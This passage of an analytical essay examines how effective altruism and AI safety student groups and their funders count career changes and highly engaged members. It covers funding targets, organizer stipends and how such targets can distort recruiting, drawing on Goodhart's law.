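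An early count can also include plans that have not yet led to anything. New changes rated 10 rose from 19 in 2016 to 50 in 2017, but the share of people already having an impact fell from 72% to 40%, so their number rose only from about 14 to 20. 80,000 Hours explained that more of the 2017 group were in graduate school, preparing for research. Many of them may have done valuable work since, but nobody could have known that at the end of 2017.

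Organizations sometimes count career changes that never happen. High Impact Professionals, which helps people who already have jobs move into more useful careers, recently removed a small number of transitions from its totals because they had not taken place. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had downgraded nine people it had once rated 10. It had also begun to record cases in which it thought it had made someone's career worse. It had found only five but suspected there were more.

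### What 80,000 Hours reports now

80,000 Hours now reports separate measures for each programme instead of trying to sum up its work in one number (80,000 Hours, 2025). Its table for the whole organization lists staff, costs and the hours people spent with its content (578,733 in 2024), but no total for career changes. Advisers held 1,317 calls in 2024, which users rated an average of 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness. The charity also knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through its job board that year, and thought the true number might be up to three times higher.

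Several of these figures are available quickly, but they measure something closer to attendance than to a change of career. The charity spent $4.8 million on online advertising and YouTube sponsorship over two and a half years, and its newsletter list doubled from about 279,000 people at the end of 2022 to 563,000 at the end of 2024. The results had generally met its expectations, but an analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting enough of the most promising users for the money, and the charity cut back.

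80,000 Hours' strictest recent count is much smaller. In the first part of 2025, it knew of 15 cases in which its headhunting had led someone to take a job that otherwise probably would have stayed unfilled. In each case, the employer had not been considering the person, and the person had not applied by any other route. These conditions partly answer whether the employer would have found someone equally good, though the charity conceded that it is hard to be sure what would have happened without the headhunting.

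80,000 Hours relied partly on employers for its latest figures, which cover the second half of 2025. Its *Half-year update* describes a survey of 91 organizations, which reported about 181 new placements through the job board. Among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, people from the board made up about a fifth of the top candidates, although the number of weaker applicants had also grown. Employers can say who got a job and how good the other applicants were, which a former student usually can't. But a placement alone doesn't show that the person would have missed the job without the board.

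Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that does similar work for animals, has scored its work in a single unit, the ICAP, since 2021. One ICAP is the value of bringing a top candidate "from seemingly nowhere" into an average job at a high-impact animal charity. This is easier to picture than a "rated 10", but someone still has to judge how many ICAPs a given career change is worth.

### Impact Academy's formula

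The training organization Impact Academy borrowed the weighted ratings from 80,000 Hours, partly to avoid the yes-or-no count of highly engaged members. It scores a person's expected career separately from its own credit for it:

(score after − score before) × influence

Impact Academy explained the formula in its public evaluation of Future Academy, a free six-month programme for 21 students and young professionals. In its example, an imaginary fellow called Alice starts with a score of 2 because she may have a useful career but seems unlikely to enter one of the organization's priority fields. By the end, she is applying for full-time junior jobs in one of those fields, and her score is 10. If she and the staff put the programme's influence at 10%, the programme gets (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8 points. At 50% influence, it would get 4. The evaluation omits the brackets, which are needed to show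 that the subtraction comes first.

This method has an advantage over counting completions or engaged members, because a programme can't do well merely by admitting people who were already heading for such careers. A fellow who arrives and leaves with a score of 10 adds nothing to the programme's score. Readers can also see which judgement affects the score most, which in Alice's case is the influence figure. Schmidt allows only four values for it: 0, 10%, 50% and 100%. A rater who thinks the true figure is about 25%, which would give 2 points, must choose between 0.8 and 4.

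Future Academy earned 22.8 points, most of them from about four fellows. It cost $229,726, or about $10,000 a point. If those four each moved from 2 to 10 at 50% influence, they earned 16 points. At 10% influence, they would have earned only 3.2, which would cut the programme's total to 10 and raise the cost per point to about $23,000. Impact Academy worried that its conclusions could easily change within six months.

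A commenter on the evaluation pointed out that an organization that recruits someone to AI safety, a course that trains them and an institute that employs them could each count the same career when calculating its cost per career change. Impact Academy replied that its influence figure was meant to deal with this. That works only if the organizations agree on their shares, since three of them could each claim 50% in good faith.

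The starting score is also less reliable than it looks. Staff know a fellow much better after six months than they did at the beginning, so her score may rise because they have noticed abilities she had all along. An organizer who wanted a better result could get one by scoring fellows slightly lower at the start, without exaggerating anyone's later success. Schmidt warned against "Goodharting" the measure, and a programme that scores its own fellows both times could do that without noticing.

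## The targets and money funders attached to groups, 2021 to 2026

Organizers have little reason to pursue a target unless they think something depends on meeting it. Between 2021 and 2026, funders published several numerical targets for student groups. Nearly all were goals for the funders' own programmes rather than conditions on organizers' pay, but an organizer who doesn't know how her funder decides on renewals may find it hard to tell the difference.

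### Eight people a year

CEA's plans for 2021 described the aim of student outreach in general terms (CEA, 2020). CEA wanted students to take "significant actions", meaning a career change or a pledge to give away 10% of their income, based on a good understanding of the movement's principles. It planned to interview people about what they had done, but did not think it was well placed to rank individuals or careers.

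CEA set numerical goals in December 2021, when it announced the Campus Specialist programme. By 2024, it wanted at least a dozen top universities to have a "Campus Centre", a mature group with an office and full-time staff. It hoped each centre would help at least eight people a year begin careers focused on the world's most important problems. CEA thought the top campuses were already producing eight to ten such people a year, including any who would have begun such careers anyway. The goal was therefore mainly for other universities to catch up.

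Answering questions about the announcement, a manager on the programme described the goal slightly differently, giving the benchmark as eight people a year becoming highly engaged. The manager also said the team's "guiding star" was finding out how to create as many highly engaged members as possible per full-time member of staff. Ruth became highly engaged in her second year and started her career at 28, so CEA could have counted her about eight years earlier under the manager's version.

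Dividing by staff can lower a group's score when it hires, even if more people become highly engaged. Suppose one organizer helps eight people a year become highly engaged, and hiring a second raises the total to 13. The ratio falls from 8 to 6.5 people per organizer, so a funder that followed it strictly would not hire the second organizer. CEA doesn't seem to have meant it to be that strict, since the same manager was fairly confident that CEA would give $3 million a year by 2025 to a specialist who had a good use for it. One group already wanted to spend about $1 million a year.

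### What one more member was worth

CEA's willingness to spend so much makes more sense in light of its $80 million valuation of a good organizer's year. On its assumptions, ten graduates add $2 million each, or $20 million a year, for 40 years, and future value is discounted by 20% a year. If the first $20 million arrives one year from now, the total in today's money is:

20/1.2 + 20/1.2² + … + 20/1.2⁴⁰ = 20 × (1 − 1.2⁻⁴⁰) / 0.2 ≈ $99.9 million

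Each further year of delay divides the total by 1.2, so the published $80 million fits a delay of a little over two years, which is short for people who may still be undergraduates. The table gives totals for longer delays. CEA said only that allowing for counterfactuals would cut the value several-fold, so the last column credits the group with a fifth of the value as an illustration.

| First year's value arrives after | Ten graduates | One graduate | One graduate, a fifth of the credit |
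|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $99.9 million | $10.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 2 years | $83.3 million | $8.3 million | $1.7 million |
| 5 years | $48.2 million | $4.8 million | $1.0 million |
| 10 years | $19.4 million | $1.9 million | $0.4 million |

The $2 million figure is the weakest part of the estimate, and the total depends heavily on it. CEA cited a rough figure from 80,000 Hours that someone in one of the most impactful roles creates millions of dollars of value a year, then applied $2 million to every highly engaged graduate. Most of those graduates will probably never hold such a role. If only one in ten does and the rest add little, every figure in the table should be about a tenth as large. The length of the career hardly affects the total, because the last 20 of the 40 years contribute less than 3% of it.

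A Campus Specialist in the United States with no work experience would have earned a starting salary of $66,900 to $80,000. CEA's published figure values one highly engaged graduate at $8 million, or at least 100 times that salary. If that value is cut to a fifth to allow for shared credit and discounted for a ten-year delay, it is still nearly five times the salary. At the published figure, the second organizer in the example above would add $40 million a year but lower the ratio that CEA called its guiding star.

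If the valuation is right, whether a group's members are real matters much more than what the group spends on food, because one doubtful case in an organizer's count is worth more than everything the funder pays her.

### Open Philanthropy's terms

When Open Philanthropy began funding organizers directly in 2022, it published criteria for choosing them but no membership target. Asya Bergal, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, wrote in its explanation of the new fellowship that she looked for organizers who were truth-seeking and open-minded. She also wanted them to understand their group's subject, or know where their understanding was weak, and to have enough social skill not to put people off. She added genuine care for the group after a commenter noticed it was missing.

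Bergal thought groups would generally do better with a small core of members and a lot of serious discussion than by focusing on attracting more people. She still thought outreach at the start of the year was worth substantial time. She was less keen on ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the material, because they could misrepresent important ideas to more people. By August 2022, her team had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly.

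Claire Zabel, who wrote the rest of the post, wanted organizers who shared the funder's goals because a group's output is fairly hard to measure and her team had little capacity to check it. But her argument for paying organizers well depended on how many good people a group would produce. She was confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it increased the chance of a very strong group, rather than a median one, by 5 percentage points. She thought a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

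For an organizer who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, that raise costs $6,750 a year. If a very strong group has eight strong members and a median one has four, a 5-point increase in the chance of being very strong rather than median adds 0.2 of a strong member on average. Each extra strong member then costs about $34,000, which is cheap if a member is worth even a small fraction of what CEA had estimated. Zabel wasn't sure that higher pay would have this effect, but thought it was worth trying for a few years.

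Open Philanthropy at first offered American undergraduate organizers the equivalent of $45,000 to $80,000 a year, scaled down for part-time work, or about $22 to $38 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year. By late 2024 the usual range was $21 to $27 an hour. Open Philanthropy based each stipend partly on the hours an organizer expected to work, and generally paid it as a lump sum. Poor results could hurt an organizer's next application, but the published terms did not provide for reducing a stipend if too few students finished the course.

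Organizers had fewer other funders to apply to if Open Philanthropy turned them down, because the EA Infrastructure Fund had stopped accepting applications for EA university groups and was sending them to Open Philanthropy and CEA. CEA was still paying some organizers. Joris and colleagues reported that 104 of the 112 organizers in its accelerator for new groups received a stipend in autumn 2022.

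According to Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship*, its fellows received about $7.6 million in grants from 2022 to 2025. By CEA's published valuation, the whole sum was worth spending if one graduate became highly engaged because of it. A funder can't use a valuation that high to choose between groups, since almost any group would pass.

### The end of most undergraduate stipends

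Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications for undergraduate stipends at the end of 2024. Its surveys had found that the money increased organizers' motivation, hours and self-reported effectiveness, and that a few could not have organized without it. Open Philanthropy called the average effect substantive but "not enormous". Organizers also reported that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends.

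The commenter Habryka objected that a funder wastes more money when it gives up cost-effective grants to look frugal. He also thought organizers would now have a more convoluted policy to explain. Another commenter replied that an organizer's main job is to attract people to an altruistic project, so it is a real drawback if pay puts those people off. The reply seems right in principle, but Open Philanthropy did not publish an estimate of how many students the stipends had put off.

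The change also affected who could afford to organize. In the comments on CEA's announcement of the handover, an organizer who ran a group alone said that a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy had done the most to make the group possible, and feared that only well-off students would be able to run groups. Another commenter guessed that financial difficulty had led few applicants to ask for money. A third replied that financial difficulty was the wrong test, since 56% of full-time undergraduates in a British survey had paid jobs, and organizing competes with those jobs for time.

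After the change in January 2025, a poor year could still lose a group its funding for snacks, room bookings or retreats, but it no longer affected most undergraduate organizers' own pay, if it ever had. Graduate students who ran AI safety and other non-EA groups could still apply for pay, at a reference rate of $25 to $32 an hour in the United States. Open Philanthropy also described smaller budgets for group expenses, with requests now commonly between $2,000 and $10,000 a year, compared with an earlier range that went up to $40,000.

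### The 2024 pilot

CEA returned to numerical targets in 2024, when it chose ten groups for closer support: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. By the 2026–27 academic year, CEA wanted each group to have at least eight new highly engaged people taking significant action, at least 50 students finishing the introductory fellowship, and 15 to 20 members attending its conferences. It also wanted each group to document how it handed over to new leaders, and it wanted at least two groups to become models for others.

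In 2021, the goal had been for eight people to start careers from a centre with a full-time team. The new goal was also eight people, but it counted those who became highly engaged in a group run mostly by students. The programme had 15 organizers across all ten campuses, and CEA was paying only two full-time organizers of EA student groups anywhere.

CEA added in a footnote that it did not want organizers to "naively optimize for these goals" and might change its main measures. In another footnote, it acknowledged that organizers had sometimes been overzealous but said groups were now "pretty far from that world". The warning is sensible, but it doesn't explain how an organizer can tell when she has gone too far, and she will remember a numerical target much more easily than a footnote.

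The pilot target of eight new highly engaged members for every 50 course completions is a rate of 16%. At Northeastern, 54 students finished the course over three terms, and the organizer, using a fairly loose definition, classed seven of them (13%) as highly engaged. The target looks demanding but possible. The comparison is rough because the pilot universities are more selective and some of their highly engaged members will have taken the course in an earlier year or skipped it. CEA's newer groups reported just over two new highly engaged members each for one semester in 2022. The pilot target was nearly twice what they would have gained by keeping up that rate all year.

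The next table divides CEA's totals for the pilot by ten, on the assumption that the number of groups did not change.

| Average per group | 2024 | 2025 | Target for 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the introductory fellowship | 11 | 24 | 50 or more |
| Highly engaged members | 4 | 8 | 8 or more new ones |
| Attended a conference | not published | not published | 15 to 20 |

Completions had doubled by 2025 but were still less than half the target. The groups seem to have reached the target for highly engaged members two years early, but the published count appears to include everyone who was highly engaged that year, including people who became so in earlier years. The number who became highly engaged that year was probably lower. CEA also overstated the growth. It reported increases of 209% in completions and 233% in highly engaged members, but those figures are roughly the 2025 totals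 as percentages of the 2024 totals. The actual increases were 108% and 133%.

The conference target is a little awkward because CEA runs the conferences. For 2025, CEA aimed to increase the number of people at each stage of its funnel by 7.5 to 10%, and it counts EA Global attendees at the same stage as highly engaged members. Its mentors encourage groups to send committed members to the conference. A student who goes may benefit a great deal, but her attendance counts toward CEA's target whether she benefits or not.

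CEA exceeded that target, with growth of 20 to 25%. There is some evidence that it didn't pursue the numbers above all else. Its internal principles put real-world impact ahead of numerical targets, and it held back from advertising its board of jobs and other opportunities because it thought the service wasn't ready, even though more visitors would have improved the figures.

### What AI safety groups have to show

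AI safety groups never had a published target like CEA's eight. Open Philanthropy's application form, *University Group Funding*, asked about "engaged members", which it defined as people currently taking part in a club reading group, fellowship or project, or engaging with the club at least once every two weeks. A student could meet that definition just by attending a social event every two weeks, so it is much closer to a count of attendance than to CEA's "highly engaged member". A group that used both definitions would probably report very different totals.

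When Kairos took over in 2025, it said it would fund groups at similar levels and hold organizers to a similar standard, with slightly different criteria. It also said groups without their own legal entity would get a card with a spending limit instead of a payment to an organizer's bank account. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026) requires each organizer to apply separately, answer several questions in writing and record spoken answers to two more. Kairos makes most decisions without a call.

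Experienced organizers who want money without mentoring fill in a different form, Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant*. They list their goals for the semester, planned activities, weekly hours and a budget. The form has no questions about the group's size, how many students finished the last course or where past members now work. Kairos may already know some of this from having mentored the organizer, but organizers can complete a renewal application without reporting any results.

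Kairos judges its own success mainly by jobs. Kairos (2026) reports that roughly 80 past participants now work full-time in AI safety. An AI agent searched for what everyone in Kairos's records was doing, and staff then checked each case, counting only jobs at organizations they considered committed to the mission. Kairos calls the total conservative. It also attributes a large fraction of the jobs mainly to its own work, citing surveys it ran before and after its programmes and the many people who had used no other AI safety programme.

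This is a better check than asking organizers to rate their members, since someone outside Kairos could repeat much of it. But the 80 come from all of Kairos's programmes, including SPAR, a large research mentoring scheme, and Kairos doesn't say how many came through student groups. It also doesn't say how many people it searched for, so readers can't work out a success rate. Even someone who used no other programme might have found a job in the field without Kairos's help.

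The evidence about individual groups is thinner. Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship* quotes an organizer's estimate that, without the programme, their group would have been about five times less impactful, if it had existed at all. The estimate may be right, but it isn't based on a comparison, because the organizer has never seen the group without the programme.

Counting research papers would be another obvious way to score groups, especially those that run technical projects. Kairos has reason to avoid this measure, because in April 2026 it argued that the field's biggest shortage was no longer of researchers but of generalists, people who can start and run projects. A group that counted papers would be training people for the less scarce work. An organizer of an AI safety group praised Kairos for looking for people who would do good, and not just for more papers on the inner workings of AI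 models.

Kairos's count of jobs has a different problem, because it would leave out trainees who end up making AI more powerful. A commenter on Kairos's announcement worried that some trainees would do this, and asked readers to imagine a field with nine such researchers for every one working on safety. If there were 900 and 100, and a programme added ten to each side, the number of safety researchers would grow by 10% and the number of others by about 1%. The organizer who had praised Kairos thought a one-for-one trade would probably still be worthwhile, because safety is more neglected. The commenter was concerned that the ten extra researchers on the other side would still speed AI up. They disagree about whether safety work can offset faster progress, and a count of jobs can't settle that.

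The money has grown much faster than this evidence. Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project* lists an $886,285 grant from Open Philanthropy to Kairos in October 2024. In 2026, Kairos raised $50 million from the same funder for two years, or about $25 million a year. That money also has to pay for workshops, research training and a programme for starting new organizations, so the share for student groups could be small. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. The announcement doesn't mention any target for jobs, members or groups that Kairos must meet to keep the money.

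### Whether anyone's pay depended on a count

None of the application forms and funding terms described here made an organizer's pay depend on a number of completions, highly engaged members or career changes. The Campus Specialist programme came closest. It promised two years of employment, with a grant of six months' salary for anyone CEA dismissed early for underperforming. CEA did not define underperformance, but a specialist could reasonably have assumed it meant falling well short of eight people a year. CEA closed the programme in 2022, long before a new two-year contract could have ended.

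Other funding decisions rested on judgement. Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship*, which paid some exceptional full-time organizers more than $100,000 a year, offered another two years to fellows who had "done good work". CEA now pays a group's expenses only if the group has an approved organizer. According to CEA's *Group Support Grants*, approval involves a 20-to-25-minute interview about effective altruism and organizing, and about three-quarters of active lead organizers pass. Anyone who fails can try again after six months.

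CEA's *Funding Approved Organizer* form calculates a score for the organizer, not the group. It lists studies, activities, jobs and donations that are common in the movement and asks which the applicant has completed. The total determines whether the form shows the applicant another page. CEA doesn't say whether it also affects approval.

CEA won't consider a group for a new grant until it has received the reports on earlier ones, and it has paused many groups' grants because a report was missing. Groups can also lose funding temporarily for reasons outside their control. In 2025, CEA's *Important announcement for groups pause of grant payouts* told them that payments would stop while CEA moved to a new grantmaking system. A gap in a group's funding therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the funder was unhappy with its results.

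Indirect evidence also suggests that CEA did not tie stipends in its accelerator to a group's number of highly engaged members. Nearly all the organizers received stipends in autumn 2022, but only 27 of the 63 groups reported how many such members they had. If the stipends had depended on that number, more groups would presumably have reported it. This fits the statement by Joris and colleagues that CEA did not mainly judge groups by their totals.

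CEA planned for most of its Community Building Grants in 2021 to be "highly valuable" according to well-defined criteria, but said it still had to develop the definitions. In the third quarter of 2021 it approved 24 of these grants, which together paid for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time organizers, or about 12 hours a week each. CEA then reported that so many students were interested that its bar for funding had risen, and that some grants from earlier that summer might no longer be competitive. An organizer could therefore do everything she had promised and still lose her funding to a stronger applicant.

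That December, CEA apologized for the fear of "opaque standards" that had developed against this background. It wrote that the instability had a strong negative emotional effect on some grantees, but did not say how many or what they thought the standards were.

CEA made a related mistake in 2022 with a two-week programme for 81 new and existing groups. The staff and mentors advising organizers also helped decide which groups to admit to the accelerator, where organizers could get a stipend. CEA found that this made some organizers feel they were being interviewed when they were supposed to be getting advice, and two wrote that the mentor meeting had felt like a job application. CEA decided to merge the two programmes. Organizers who are being assessed have a good reason not to mention problems such as fellows dropping out, though those may be the problems they most need help with.

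An unstated standard does not necessarily put less pressure on organizers. If CEA had said that eight highly engaged members guaranteed a renewal, an organizer with eight could have stopped worrying about recruiting a ninth. An organizer who knew only that CEA wanted as many such members as possible, and that other applicants were getting stronger, could not be sure that any number was enough.

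## How a target for engaged members can distort an organizer's choices

Some students become highly engaged much faster than others, so an organizer who wants a higher count has a reason to favour them. In May 2022 Theo Hawking, who had stayed away from the group at his own university, argued in *Bad omens in current community building* that groups were driving away some of the people the movement most needed. The post drew more than 130 comments, including some from people who had run or supported student groups.

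### What Hawking saw

Hawking's most concrete complaints were about routine practices. Some organizers introduced newcomers to effective altruism by reading from a prepared script, and some kept notes on students in a sales-style contact database without asking the students. One of his friends said he would "run far" from almost any group that tried to recruit him with a speech someone else had written. It bothered Hawking that many organizers didn't find any of this odd. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" make them.

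He also described several people who had not joined. One friend went to an introductory talk, now has a career that 80,000 Hours recommends, and still finds it useful to ask what an effective altruist would do. She never joined because the movement seemed to require total commitment. Another friend took the introductory fellowship and raised objections in the first session. The organizers thanked him, gave no satisfying answer, and kept building on the claims he had disputed. A third, a statistician who hopes to donate part of his income, calls the movement a cult, though as far as Hawking knew he had never attended its events. Hawking himself was put off when a committee member offered him a walk and career advice, which reminded him of student religious groups. Older members who never tried to convert him later changed his mind.

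These stories come from one person's circle, and they don't all show the same fault. One man never came to an event, so an organizer's script can't have put him off. The friend with the recommended career may even be a success. Aaron Gertler, who had started Yale's group in 2014, replied that she already had the qualities that matter most in an effective altruist. CEA's 2021 definition didn't require anyone to accept the label either, so the movement may not have lost her, even if her group couldn't count her toward its target. The friend who got thanks instead of answers is the clearest example of what worried Hawking.

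Some commenters on *Bad omens in current community building* were less troubled by the scripts once they saw examples. The Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups, offered organizers a transcript for an introductory talk. One commenter had imagined an organizer reading aloud in a one-to-one conversation, and saw nothing wrong with a standard talk, since a national campaign might well write one for its local branches. Another replied that organizers also used scripts in small discussions, where reading aloud would be stranger. One commenter had seen fraternities and student publications keep records similar to the groups' databases. An organizer from an unrelated group said it kept them too, but asked people's permission first. Asking permission would address much of Hawking's objection and take an organizer a few seconds.

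### From a broad aim to a number

Hawking looked for a cause in how the movement measured success, because bad manners alone wouldn't explain why so many groups had the same habits. He argued that a broad aim has been reduced to a count by the time it reaches the organizer, who never hears from the people she puts off. In his account, she therefore spends her time on students who agree quickly, and some of them become organizers and do the same. These are all empirical claims, and Hawking offered no data for any of them. His conclusion also depends on how much more one student's work is worth than another's, which is partly a forecast and partly a matter of values.

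Hawking thought the people who set the movement's strategy pictured a community that was larger but also reasoned and coordinated well, while a student a year into university would hear only that she should make other people enthusiastic, and that she had succeeded if the number of highly engaged members had grown by the end of the year. An aim narrowed in this way at least once, when a CEA manager described the goal for campus centres in terms of highly engaged members instead of careers.

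Gertler replied that nearly all the leaders he knew were "obsessed" with good reasoning. He had seen people discuss more than 100 candidates for jobs or grants, and they usually cared most about how a candidate thought. Agreement with the movement was usually a formality. His account is useful evidence of what leaders want, but Hawking had already assumed that their aims were good. Gertler also conceded that a group might fail to carry out those aims, and that organizers could more easily over-optimize for agreement than for reasoning because agreement is easier to measure.

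Another commenter had seen about five people hired as community builders and thought that friendliness, productivity and familiarity with the movement had mattered more than reasoning. Gertler accepted that a very friendly candidate might be chosen over a better thinker to start a new group. He added that a group often has only one or two people willing to lead it, so its leaders may not reflect what the movement values.

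James Aung of the Global Challenges Project raised a stronger objection to the argument in his reply. He agreed that organizers favoured students who already agreed with them, but doubted that the count was the reason. He said most organizers he knew had only a few hours a week for the group alongside plenty of university work, and talked to students who agreed because those conversations were easier. He found CEA's measure vague and thought most groups were too chaotic to optimize well for anything. He wrote that pressure from funders to produce highly engaged members "would be super bad", but he had seen little sign of it and asked for anecdotes to the contrary. One of the accounts that followed came from Dave Banerjee, a former group president.

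Hawking and Aung expect much the same behaviour but give different causes for it, and a funder could in principle find out which is right. If the target is the cause, organizers should spend more time with critics after the funder drops it. If the cause is a shortage of time, dropping the target will change little, and more paid hours might help. The two causes can also work together, because an organizer with unlimited time could talk to everyone, whatever the target.

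### The people an organizer never hears from

A student who dislikes an introductory talk usually leaves without saying why. Hawking pointed out that even if an organizer asks, the student may give a vague answer to end the conversation. The organizer will hear even less from students who decided against the group before the talk because a friend called it a cult.

This makes it hard to tell whether a recruiting method works. Suppose a scripted talk wins one more member than an ordinary talk would have, but puts off 40 listeners who each had a 5% chance of joining later. On average, the group loses two members to gain one. The organizer will include the new member in her report to the funder, but she can't identify the two she lost, because each of the 40 listeners probably wouldn't have joined anyway.

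*Potential Pitfalls in University EA Community Building*, the written version of a 2023 EA Global talk, accepts much of this. In one invented example, Skeptical Serena asks whether anyone can predict the long-run effects of an action. Zealous Zack replies that even 20-year studies show good results. She starts to explain why that doesn't answer her question, but he is already talking to someone else, because he wants to reach as many people as possible. The talk warns that good attendance figures can reassure an organizer who is making this mistake. It draws on almost seven years around university groups, but its evidence is anecdotal. The speaker later thought they had probably become too worried about the risks.

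A Cambridge organizer who commented on Hawking's post had an unusual chance to learn what people said as they walked away. At a freshers' fair, volunteers at a related group's table, just beyond the effective altruism one, overheard about ten groups of three people call effective altruism a cult. These 30 or so critics were 1 to 1.5% of the 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed by. The true share was probably higher, since the volunteers can't have heard everyone. But the organizer's impression was that many of the critics had already come across the movement, in which case the table had not put them off.

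Other commenters doubted that such remarks meant much. One wrote that no social movement of real size had ever avoided mockery or suspicion. When Gertler was starting the Yale group, people often suspected that effective altruism was after their money, although he wrote all the group's material himself and had no connection to the wider movement. He expected complaints to increase as the movement grew, even if the average opinion of it stayed the same. If 1% of the people who hear about a group think it is a cult, the number who think so will rise from 10 to 100 as its audience grows from 1,000 to 10,000.

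Gertler is right that the number of complaints can't show that outreach has got worse. But Hawking cared more about who a group puts off than how many, and even if the share put off stayed at 1%, it could include most of the best critics. To find out, someone would have to follow up a random sample of the students who came at least once, including those who never returned. Hawking suggested that if groups were driving away such critics, things might look much as they did in 2022. That is a good reason to investigate, but it also means that how things looked in 2022 was not evidence for his view.

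### Alice and Bob

Hawking invented two students to show which students a group might lose. Alice has argued with communists, cryptocurrency enthusiasts and members of the alt-right, so she is used to strange ideas and to arguments she can't immediately answer, and she reserves judgement. In the first session of the fellowship she disputes some of the assumptions, and the organizers thank her and carry on. Bob has arrived at university unsure what to do with his life and would like someone to tell him. The arguments amaze him. He isn't sure they are right, or how he would find out if they weren't, but they come with important work and a close group of friends.

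An organizer who wants more highly engaged members would rather talk to Bob about helping to run the group than to Alice about the foundations of ethics. Hawking acknowledged that this might be the right choice in any single case.

| | Bob | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer's time needed | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| Chance of becoming highly engaged | 60% | 30% |
| Expected members per hour | 0.12 | 0.015 |
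| Value per hour if Alice's work is worth ten times Bob's | 0.12 | 0.15 |

An hour spent on Bob produces eight times as many expected members as an hour spent on Alice, so an organizer judged by the member count should choose him. But if Alice's eventual work would be worth more than eight times his, the organizer would do more good by choosing her. If it would be worth ten times his, choosing her would do 25% more expected good per hour.

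The effect on the organizer's report is much larger. With 40 hours to spend in a term, she could help eight students like Bob and expect 4.8 highly engaged members, or help two like Alice and expect 0.6. Those 0.6 members would be worth as much as six like Bob, but there is a 49% chance that neither student would become highly engaged and she would have nothing to report. An organizer whose grant comes up for renewal every year could take that chance only if her funder were very patient.

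The case for spending time on Alice is even stronger if the organizer counts only the difference they made. Suppose Bob has a 40% chance of becoming highly engaged without any help, while Alice has no chance without it. Five hours with Bob then add only 20 percentage points to his chance, or 0.04 members per hour. Alice's work would need to be worth only about 2.7 times his to justify spending the time on her.

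The argument's weak point is the claim that Alice's work is worth so much more than Bob's. If it were worth only five times as much, she would yield 0.075 per hour in the original example, and an organizer using the plain count would have chosen the right student. Hawking justified a high figure partly with a survey in which leaders of the movement ranked the skills it lacked. Policy expertise, management and the ability to set priorities all ranked above technical AI skills. He guessed that people with some of these skills, especially setting priorities, would be slower to accept a new set of arguments. A commenter pointed out that the survey was nearly three years old. Hawking also agreed that focusing on highly engaged members made more sense in AI safety, where he thought one person working on the problem was worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who merely found it important.

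Another commenter called Alice and Bob "the merest speculation" and proposed Cindy and Dennis instead. The movement attracts Cindy because she is independent-minded and sceptical. Dennis wants something to believe in and joins whichever group has the next table at the fair. There may well be more Cindys than Alices, since a movement that tells people to question how they give to charity ought to appeal to people who like asking questions. Both stories could be true. One commenter suggested that effective altruism could attract unusually careful thinkers overall while some of its groups' habits still drove a few of them away.

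Even an organizer who accepts Hawking's argument can't be sure which student is Alice. Some people dispute every assumption because they enjoy disputing, and Yale's interviewers couldn't even predict which applicants would stay involved. Suppose one sceptic in five would do work worth ten times Bob's, and the other four would do work worth the same as his. The average sceptic's work would then be worth 2.8 times Bob's, well below the eight times needed in the original example. The organizer would be right to choose Bob unless she could tell which sceptics would do the more valuable work.

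A new group may also need a few Bobs before it can do anything for Alice. A commenter on *Community Builders Spend Too Much Time Community Building* thought that members could help one another learn only if at least three of them were already seriously committed, and that new groups might benefit from "overmarketing" until they had that core. This seems reasonable for a first term, but the people who respond to the marketing may soon be running the group.

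### When recruits become organizers

Hawking worried most about the effects over several years. He imagined a method that produces ten highly engaged members a year for each organizer, two of whom go on to use it themselves. If each organizer serves for one year, the number of organizers doubles annually, and together they recruit 310 members in five years. A more careful organizer who recruits four members a year and trains one successor to do the same starts a chain that recruits 20 in that time. If each method starts with one organizer, the fast one accounts for 94% of the members after five years. Hawking also noted that if a movement doubles every year, half its members will have belonged for less than a year.

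Real groups have rarely grown like that. The groups outside CEA's pilot reported about 38% more highly engaged members in 2025 than in 2024, and many groups struggle to find even one successor. Hawking himself pointed out that people also come to the movement through talks and websites, which attract different kinds of people.

His claim that small losses will "compound" holds only if each generation of organizers is worse at keeping sceptics than the last. Suppose half of each year's new students are sceptics, and a group keeps sceptics only 80% as often as everyone else. With the same methods, sceptics will make up about 44% of its recruits every year. If the rate dropped from 80% to 60% and then to 40%, their share would fall from 44% to 38% and then to 29%.

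That could happen, because a Bob who has never had to defend the ideas against an Alice may not know how to answer the next one. *Potential Pitfalls in University EA Community Building* argues that an organizer's habits of reasoning shape those of the whole group. Gertler also thought the people keenest to lead groups might be the most sociable and enthusiastic, while better thinkers took other roles. But nobody in the discussion had compared several generations of organizers at the same university, so their evidence fits a steady loss of sceptics as well as it fits a growing one.

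### Four ways the count can mislead

Hawking blamed Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can fail someone who relies on it. These failures often occur together, but it helps to tell them apart because an honest organizer can avoid only some of them.

The regressional variant needs no misconduct at all. A group's reported count is its true number of highly engaged members plus some error, so a funder that picks the highest counts is also picking groups whose errors happened to be high. Suppose the true numbers are normally distributed around an average of four, with a standard deviation of two, and the errors are equally spread out around zero. The best estimate for a group that reports ten is then only seven:

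4 + (10 − 4) × 2² / (2² + 2²) = 7

The funder should still prefer that group to one that reports six, but it shouldn't expect ten members.

The extremal variant appears when someone pushes a measure beyond the range in which it worked. Among students who give a group between one and five hours a week, those who give more may well be more likely to do useful work later. An organizer who encourages members to give 30 hours a week has no evidence that this still holds. Gertler had heard that some groups now took up most of their members' free time and left them with few friends outside the group. Such a student has less time to learn a useful skill and hears fewer outside opinions about whether the group is right.

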